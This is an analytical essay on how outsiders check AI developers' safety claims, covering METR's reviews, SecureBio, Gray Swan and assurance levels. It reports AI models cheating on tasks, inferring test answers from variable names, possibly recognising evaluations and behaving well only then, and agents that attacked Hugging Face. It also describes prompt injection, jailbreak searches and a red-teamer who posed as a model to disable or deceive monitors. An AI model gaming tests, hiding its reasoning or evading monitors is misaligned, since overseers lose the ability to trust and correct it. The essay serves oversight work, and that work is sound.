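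The virology test allows a rare direct comparison between a developer's result and an outsider's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote the questions and also ran the test on a pre-release version of Astra. The model scored 57.8% with refused questions left out, and the comparable figure from OpenAI's run is 60.2%. If both runs used the same 322 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the two results agree. Both are far above the human expert average of 22.1%.

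This agreement supports OpenAI's decision to apply its stricter biological safeguards. Both results are well over the threshold, so the decision didn't depend on a precise score.

### Do the safeguards work as well as claimed?

OpenAI and SecureBio also both measured how often Astra refuses dangerous biology requests:

| | Sol (%) | Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe response to severe requests | 94.3 | 99.8 |
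| OpenAI: safe response to dual-use requests | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| SecureBio: refused requests that it thinks a model should refuse | 66.2 | 82.9 |
| OpenAI: did not refuse harmless requests | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| SecureBio: allowed harmless requests | 99 | 95.3 |

OpenAI and SecureBio both found that Astra refuses more dangerous requests than Sol, and also a few more harmless ones. However, they reported different failure rates. In OpenAI's tests, 0.2% to 3% of the responses were unsafe, while in SecureBio's test, 17.1% of the requests got through.

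OpenAI's figures could still be right, because SecureBio wrote its own requests and may want models to refuse some things that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio has also said that the answers that get through vary in risk. But OpenAI wrote both the policy and the test, so its figure mostly measures how well the model follows OpenAI's rules. SecureBio's figure is more useful to someone who doubts that those rules are strict enough.

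Results differ in a similar way for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the model will follow them. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks. At that rate, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at most 3.1% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 of its own attacks and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts.

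Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder, since it had selected them from earlier competitions. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it uses in its internal test, so Astra could have become especially good at resisting that attacker. Astra still improved over Sol on Gray Swan's test, where Sol's rate was 27.0%.

OpenAI also hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software attacks, and the company added protections against them. Its searchers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, and one part of the work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The four companies' result is hard to interpret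 without knowing how many attempts they made.

### DeepSeek and Kimi

Safeguards matter less for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards with further training. Government testers have therefore focused on how capable these models are.

CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a gap of two months. In July 2026, Britain's AISI published a comparison limited to cyber tasks, which found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. This supports CAISI's view that DeepSeek's figures were too favorable, but suggests that the lag is shorter on cyber tasks than across CAISI's wider set of tests.

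Shorter lags matter for safety because a developer can't withdraw an open model after release. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In a joint preliminary assessment, AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was behind the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. AISI and CAISI are government bodies of countries that compete with China in AI, but anyone can download the open models and check the findings.

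### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

Even accurate results don't prove a safety claim if the threshold is arbitrary. OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology, at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. It based this decision on four tests of biological prediction, all of which Astra scored below the threshold on. In a test on designing harmless viruses for medical use, Astra scored 0.528 out of 1, and the threshold was 0.600.

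OpenAI admits that the thresholds are hard to set. For the three newest tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Outsiders can't repeat those tests because they use unpublished laboratory data. The secrecy protects against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether 0.600 marks a real change in danger or is just a round number that the model hadn't reached.

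SecureBio didn't repeat any of the four tests. Astra was the first model it had tested that could design workable proteins within the time and computing limits, but on OpenAI's virus design test, Astra did no better than Sol, which scored 0.529. The results don't contradict each other, since the tasks differ, but they show that the choice of test affects whether a model appears to be getting closer to the threshold.

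An older test, which OpenAI has retired, illustrates why a low score may not mean that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%, far below the threshold of 30%. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. If the score is the percentage of correct picks, both models did worse than guessing, more likely because of how they answered than because they lacked biological knowledge. OpenAI gave a different reason for retiring the test, saying that some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a variable in the test software.

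Weak thresholds are common in AI developers' safety policies, which set out in advance what precautions to take in response to test results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, often because its threshold used words like "severe" with no way to measure them.

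The scores involve judgement, and the researchers graded the companies' promises rather than their practices. A developer with a vague policy may still test carefully. But Stelling and colleagues identify a practical problem for anyone checking a safety claim. If a policy never states the highest acceptable risk, an outsider can confirm every test result and still be unable to show that the developer drew the wrong conclusion.

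## Can reviewing a developer's own evaluations replace independent testing?

Reviewing a developer's own evaluations can expose mistakes that no outside test would find, but it can't replace independent testing. In 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and decided that the evidence did not support the conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

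A methodology review, which involves no new tests, can cover both a developer's methods and its conclusions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, uses the term more narrowly to mean checking whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures. A quiz about dangerous microbes, for instance, may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. The Forum uses "holistic review" for checking the reasoning that leads from test results to a safety conclusion. METR mostly checked the tests when it reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss, and mostly checked the reasoning when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

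### OpenAI's argument for review

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, could become through malicious retraining. It simulated an attacker with technical skill and plenty of computing power:

1. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, so that it would stop refusing them.
2. It trained one version to browse the web and to use experts' data on biological risks. It trained another version on hacking challenges.
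3. It tested whether either version reached "High", the danger level below "Critical" in its safety rules, and concluded that neither did.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outsiders could not usefully have repeated this work because few have the infrastructure and expertise. The company asked them to criticise its methods instead.

That argument is reasonable, because an outsider who retrained the model with a tenth of the computing power would be a weak attacker and could make the model look safer than it is. Advice that strengthens OpenAI's experiment is more useful than a weaker version of the same experiment.

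But only the retraining needs unusual infrastructure. Once OpenAI has retrained a model, outsiders can test it by ordinary means, as SecureBio did. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio found the retrained model generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1, which had not had such training, and worse than OpenAI's o3. The retrained model's scores would be too low if OpenAI had retrained it badly, and the methodology review was supposed to catch that kind of mistake. So OpenAI's argument supports adding a review to independent tests, but not replacing them with one.

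### gpt-oss: 17 recommendations and a missing threshold

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method. METR received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. The reviewers could also question OpenAI's researchers for an hour.

OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

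METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Seven of the 17 were about elicitation, six were about further tests, three were requests for information, and one was a proposed safeguard. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a similar model counted as High.

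That made errors in ProtocolQA especially serious, and an earlier version of the test had overstated how well models did. OpenAI corrected the problem and re-ran all the models. It also added procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data to better prepare the simulated attacker for this task.

METR says OpenAI reported incorporating nine of METR's 17 recommendations, though METR's own table adds up to eight. According to OpenAI's model card, the three reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other two reviewers made only five, yet six of the urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some items, so the share of accepted recommendations is a poor measure of what the review achieved.

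OpenAI only partly answered METR's most important request, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. But it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR counts its other five urgent recommendations as implemented.

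OpenAI's tacit knowledge test shows why the missing criteria matter. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score. Whether these models count as better than experts therefore depends on which figure OpenAI uses. METR's statement that o3 beat the experts on three tests presumably relies on the lower one. A reviewer who doesn't know which figure OpenAI's rule specifies can't check whether OpenAI followed the rule.

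### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It defined sabotage as harmful actions, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

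Much of the case concerned matters that outsiders can't test, such as how Anthropic had trained its models and how it monitored them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unpublished material that METR saw, including the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint.

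METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Among the assumptions were these:

- Training had not silently reduced a dangerous ability, so that it would fail to show up in tests.
- Training had not penalised the model for suspicious thoughts in its written reasoning.
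- Nobody had seen the model, or any earlier checkpoint, do badly on a test on purpose.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The answers remain confidential.

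The checklist led Anthropic to discover its own mistake. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises such signs, the model may stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outside test would probably not have revealed this, because the evidence was inside the company.

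An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The difference of 11 may not be the number Anthropic fixed, because some of the 12 issues in the published version are new. Anthropic also fixed problems that METR had raised only in conversation or in other messages.

Most of the remaining objections concern Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 being easy to jailbreak was a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR considers this very weak evidence, since how easily someone can trick a model has little to do with how capable it is.

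More seriously, METR thinks Opus 4 could have learned to recognise Anthropic's tests of its behaviour without ever writing that it was being tested. If so, its good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR could find this gap by reading the report, but measuring its effect would take new experiments. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

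METR also compared the full report with the public version. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every deletion and judged that the deletions were justified. Readers of a redacted report can't check either point themselves, even by testing the model.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail.

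The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees put the chance at 30%, they would all choose this answer, and Anthropic could report that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But 30% is far from "very low". METR recommends adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

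Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of these exchanges. The procedure also can correct mistakes in only one direction. If any of the other 11 employees had misread the question and answered too low, nobody would have asked them about it.

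One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Yet the risk report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, counting the missing answer as a no. The correct result was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer.

METR found other problems with the survey:

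- The survey opened by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached Anthropic's next danger level. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards low answers.
- In METR's earlier research, software developers were bad at judging how AI affected their own work.
- Sixteen people are a small sample. Even if all 16 had clearly answered no, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree (1 − 0.05^(1/16)).

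A better survey would not fix another gap in the argument, which is that Anthropic tried to rule out only full automation of AI research. METR points out that AI could greatly speed up progress by doing all the engineering and experiments while humans still choose the direction.

METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by its own evaluations, which indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and by months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

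METR's review of a separate report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, also relied on outside evidence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR also drew on its own estimate of the model's time horizon and on early results from several unreleased tests.

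Evidence from public use doesn't exist before a model is released, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the model. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information about automated research. If the answers had been inadequate, METR would have rated some of the issues "critical", its term for problems that undermine the main conclusion.

### What each method catches

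The cases suggest the following comparison:

| Problem | Methodology review | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion goes beyond the data | Good at finding it | Can contradict the conclusion, but can't locate the faulty step |
| The developer misreports a result | Finds it if the reviewer sees the underlying data | Finds it if the result is repeatable, which a staff survey is not |
| Important evidence is missing | Can point out the gap | Can fill some gaps |
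| The developer leaves out unfavourable runs | Usually misses it | Produces its own runs |
| Weak elicitation | Can suspect it, but not measure it | Finds it if the tester elicits more |
| Errors in the test software | Usually misses them | A re-run can reveal them |
| Invented data | Usually misses it | A re-run can expose a false score |
| Problems in how the developer trained the model | Can find them if the developer answers honestly | Usually misses them |

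METR's reviews include examples of the problems that reviews are good at finding. Anthropic inferred more from jailbreaks than the data supported, its report miscounted an answer, and OpenAI's criteria for High were missing.

The gpt-oss review also shows that a reviewer may see little of the actual test runs. The transcripts METR initially received came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss-120b, and METR later relied on the published paper to judge OpenAI's changes. Who selects the transcripts also matters. If 2% of all transcripts reveal a problem, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one of them. If the developer picks the 100, the reviewer might see none.

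Reviewers can't easily tell from reading a developer's evaluations whether weak elicitation made the model look less capable than it is. One of the urgent recommendations for gpt-oss was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI did this only in its hacking tests because it expected little benefit in the others. OpenAI may well have been right, but a reviewer would need to run the tests to find out. METR faced the same difficulty with Opus 4. It thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive harness, such as one that combines 1,000 attempts by voting. Anthropic's system card had no results from such a harness, so METR could only call this plausible.

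Errors in test software are hard to spot for a similar reason. The Forum warns that a methodology review can't catch problems that emerge only when someone runs the test. Sahil Chaudhary blamed a bug of this kind for some of Reflection 70B's inflated scores, and a description of his method could have been flawless despite the bug.

METR reported no sign of invented data in any of these reviews, but it would have had trouble noticing any. For example, Anthropic argued partly from the similarity between Opus 4 and an earlier model, and METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4. After the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's answers, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Unlike a drug regulator, METR has no legal power to inspect a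 company's records.

Independent testers depend on the developer's honesty too, since a company could give them a different checkpoint from the one it releases. But they can repeat their tests once the model is publicly available.

### Most of the reviews came after the launch

Only the gpt-oss review took place early enough to affect a release:

| Subject of the review | Model's release | Time of the review |
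|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Several weeks before release |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | May 2025 (Opus 4), August 2025 (Opus 4.1) | 20 August to 28 October 2025 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | February to March 2026 |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |

The pilot review took ten weeks and ended about five months after Opus 4's release. The review on automated research took seven and a half weeks, and METR published it in May, about three months after Opus 4.6's release. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

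Reviews can be faster than this, since Anthropic was still trying out the process and part of the time went into revising its reports. But a thorough review needs several rounds of questions. METR asked for details about the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning only after reading Anthropic's first answer, and a reviewer with a few days before a launch might not have time for such follow-up questions.

The Forum says methodology reviews are most valuable early on, while a developer can still change its tests. OpenAI followed this approach with gpt-oss, which gave it time to re-run ProtocolQA and add training data before the release. But early reviewers have to comment on tests before the final results exist.

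### The Frontier Risk Report: tests and inside information together

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR combined its own tests with non-public information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could begin running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

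METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff were using them. It ran four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and set the models eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. The companies described their monitoring systems and privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

For some questions, METR used both information from the companies and its own tests. To judge whether monitors could rely on a model's written reasoning, it obtained information about the models' architecture and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. It also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. A model that does badly on hard tasks without written reasoning will usually write its reasoning down when it attempts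 one, which gives monitors something to read. METR needed the companies' statements to learn how the models had been trained, and the benchmarks to measure how much the models depended on written reasoning.

METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. One of its researchers worked at the company for weeks with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving model and trying to disable or deceive the monitors. In the pilot review, METR had only received evidence about how accurate the monitors were. It had considered testing them with its own examples, but dropped the idea because the examples didn't match the behaviour Anthropic was monitoring for.

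The design avoids the problem of launch dates because METR assesses the companies over a period instead of one model at its release, and can repeat the assessment regularly. It still relies partly on the companies' own statements, for instance about training, and needs all of them to cooperate.

### When is a review enough?

A review can be enough to reject a claim. Without testing the model, a reviewer can show that a developer's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, as METR did with the survey. The conclusion may still be true, and METR thought it was in this case. Confirming a claim takes more, because the reviewer also has to know that the evidence is genuine and complete.

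Reviewers can come close to confirming a claim when the result is far from the threshold. Suppose a model scores 10% on a dangerous task and the threshold is 54%. Slightly better elicitation would not change the conclusion, so a careful check of the method may be enough for a cautious outsider. If the model scores 50%, a better prompt or a few more attempts could push it over the threshold, so someone independent should run the test. The Forum also thinks limited checks may be sufficient for models far from a threshold, and suggests repeating tests whose results fall close to one.

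For some claims, a review is the only practical option. Outsiders can't re-run Anthropic's training to see whether it discouraged honest reasoning, and few could retrain a large model as thoroughly as OpenAI did. In such cases, reviewers should treat the conclusion as conditional on the developer's honesty and test what they can, as SecureBio did with the retrained gpt-oss.

A review is a poor substitute for independent testing when an outsider could run the test. Reading how a developer obtained its score on a public benchmark is less convincing than repeating the run, and often not much cheaper. A review is also insufficient when a developer has a strong reason to hide a bad result, as it might just before an important launch.

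Developers can also decline to have a review at all. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not. Once a model is public, outsiders can test it without an invitation.

Where both methods are available, it makes sense to start the review first, because it can show which tests are worth an outsider's time. In its review of gpt-oss, METR identified ProtocolQA as the biology test most likely to decide whether a model counted as High. An independent tester who could repeat only one of OpenAI's biology tests should have picked that one.

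## How independent are the outside testers?

Outside testers with the most access to a model usually depend most on its developer. METR could review Anthropic's risk reports in depth only because Anthropic chose to share unpublished evidence with it. A developer can influence the results by choosing the testers, paying them, limiting their access or time, and controlling what they publish.

### Choosing and paying the tester

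Before a release, the developer chooses the testers, because only the developer can give them the model. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, as direct payment or subsidised use of its models, and some decline it. No payment depends on the result.

That rule prevents a bonus for a flattering report, but a tester may still worry about the next contract. The worry is realistic, since pollution auditors in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them.

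Testers can raise money from sources other than the developers they test. METR, a nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Smaller groups may find this harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators still need a viable business model.

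Even a tester that takes no money from a developer depends on that developer for access to its next model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Access and time

By default, OpenAI gives testers models intended for the public. When it thinks a test needs more access, it may also provide early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. It can also agree not to store the tester's questions, which protects a private test set.

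For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. It also answered questions about its safety practices and told METR about internal incidents.

METR still considers this kind of access too shallow to determine whether a later model that misbehaves much less than Sol is safer or has learned to avoid detection. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. METR says that explaining a drop in misbehavior would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

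Too little time can also leave a tester with incomplete evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

The researchers also had too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

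### Who decides what to publish?

According to excerpts from OpenAI's contract, testers may use their results for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date, and anything the tester discovered by using that model. The restriction therefore covers testers' findings as well as the trade secrets behind them.

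Under this definition, results from a model become easier to publish once it is on sale, but results from a checkpoint that OpenAI never releases stay confidential. In one excerpt, the confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The agreement's terms are also confidential, so a tester bound by them would need permission to describe them.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on its evaluation of Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of their review. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

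METR accepts these terms because it wants developers to be able to share technical details without them spreading further. It thinks a check for accidental leaks is reasonable. It also wants to try out ways of doing outside evaluations before anyone adds the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

A veto can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. Suppose a share *q* of all outside tests reaches an unfavourable conclusion, and developers block a share *b* of those. Then

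$$\text{unfavourable share of published reports}=\frac{q(1-b)}{1-qb}$$

If 30% of the tests are unfavourable and developers block two thirds of those, only 12.5% of the published reports are unfavourable. There is no evidence that developers block nearly this many. METR (2026), for example, published its negative verdict on Anthropic's case about automated research. But readers can't estimate the share that developers block unless they know which tests took place, so it helps if testers announce each test before it starts.

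Developers can also influence a report less directly than by vetoing it. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The researchers stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report left out nothing important to its conclusions. However, they admitted that some of their decisions reflected a fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. A better contract wouldn't remove that fear, because developers could still choose not to invite them.

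Anthropic used narrower terms for three outside studies of how people use Claude, one of them by METR. Anthropic limited its contractual review to user privacy, its own confidential information, information that could help people break its usage policies, and research accuracy. Accuracy is probably the easiest of these grounds to apply too broadly, since a company can sincerely think an unwelcome conclusion is inaccurate.

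### Testers who need no permission

Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and the ARC Prize Foundation mostly test models that are already available, so developers have much less control over what these groups publish. For example, Epoch published a much lower FrontierMath score for o3 than OpenAI had claimed, and Artificial Analysis contradicted the claims about Reflection 70B.

These testers give up several things in return:

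- **Timing.** Their results usually arrive after customers have started using the model, which is too late to affect the decision to release it.
- **Depth.** They see a model's answers but not its training records. They could not have discovered that Anthropic's training might have put pressure on Claude Opus 4's written reasoning.
- **Models without safeguards.** If a closed model refuses dangerous questions, these testers can't tell how much it knows. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem.

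These testers are not completely independent either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and its contract prevented Epoch from disclosing this for a time. ARC Prize almost certainly needed early access to publish its launch-day results for GPT-6 Astra, and a developer could withhold that access next time. Artificial Analysis is a business, so it matters how much of its income comes from companies it ranks. When a model is closed, all three must accept the developer's terms or go without a score, as ARC Prize did with Fable 5.

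### Four levels of assurance

The label "independently assessed" could describe three weeks of testing through an API or several years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such assessments. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
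|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with and without safety filters; written reasoning; company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some model internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
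| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections by several teams | Small hidden training runs; selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It would also check that the audited model is the one customers get. AAL-4 is meant for situations where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

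Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed further research. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

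One objection to the scheme is that its lowest level, AAL-1, may reassure people too much. A customer who reads "audited, AAL-1" may not know that the auditor took the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

The higher levels create different problems because they require a close relationship between auditor and company. An auditor who works inside a company for years may start to think like its staff, and one who works for several companies could leak secrets between them. At AAL-3, the scheme tries to prevent the first problem by requiring someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and by having an oversight body inspect it. These rules seem at least as important as the extra access.

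A single level can also hide an uneven assessment, such as one with excellent access but only a few weeks to test. Several of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted it, so people with no stake in auditing should check the cost estimates and recommended levels.

### OpenAI's playbook for outside tests

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice on making outside tests valid. It asks each report to state which kind of claim it tests: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how models compare. The report should also describe the harness, safeguards, number of attempts and computing budget, and explain how the testers looked for problems such as cheating, refusals and contamination.

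In one of the playbook's examples, METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. In another, the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's token budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

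OpenAI also gives testers guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those measuring capability to run at least a baseline in Codex. This makes testers less likely to underestimate a model on dangerous tasks, but it could make comparisons between companies unfair. The playbook suggests Codex CLI, OpenAI's own software, as a possible shared harness for every company's coding models.

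The playbook doesn't cover who should pay testers or who decides what they publish. A tester could follow all of its advice and still need OpenAI's permission to release the result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

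OpenAI's own conditions, set out on 22 September, include time for a company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but without a time limit it could in effect let the company block publication.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

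Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in mid-October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ a great deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
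| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions; information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

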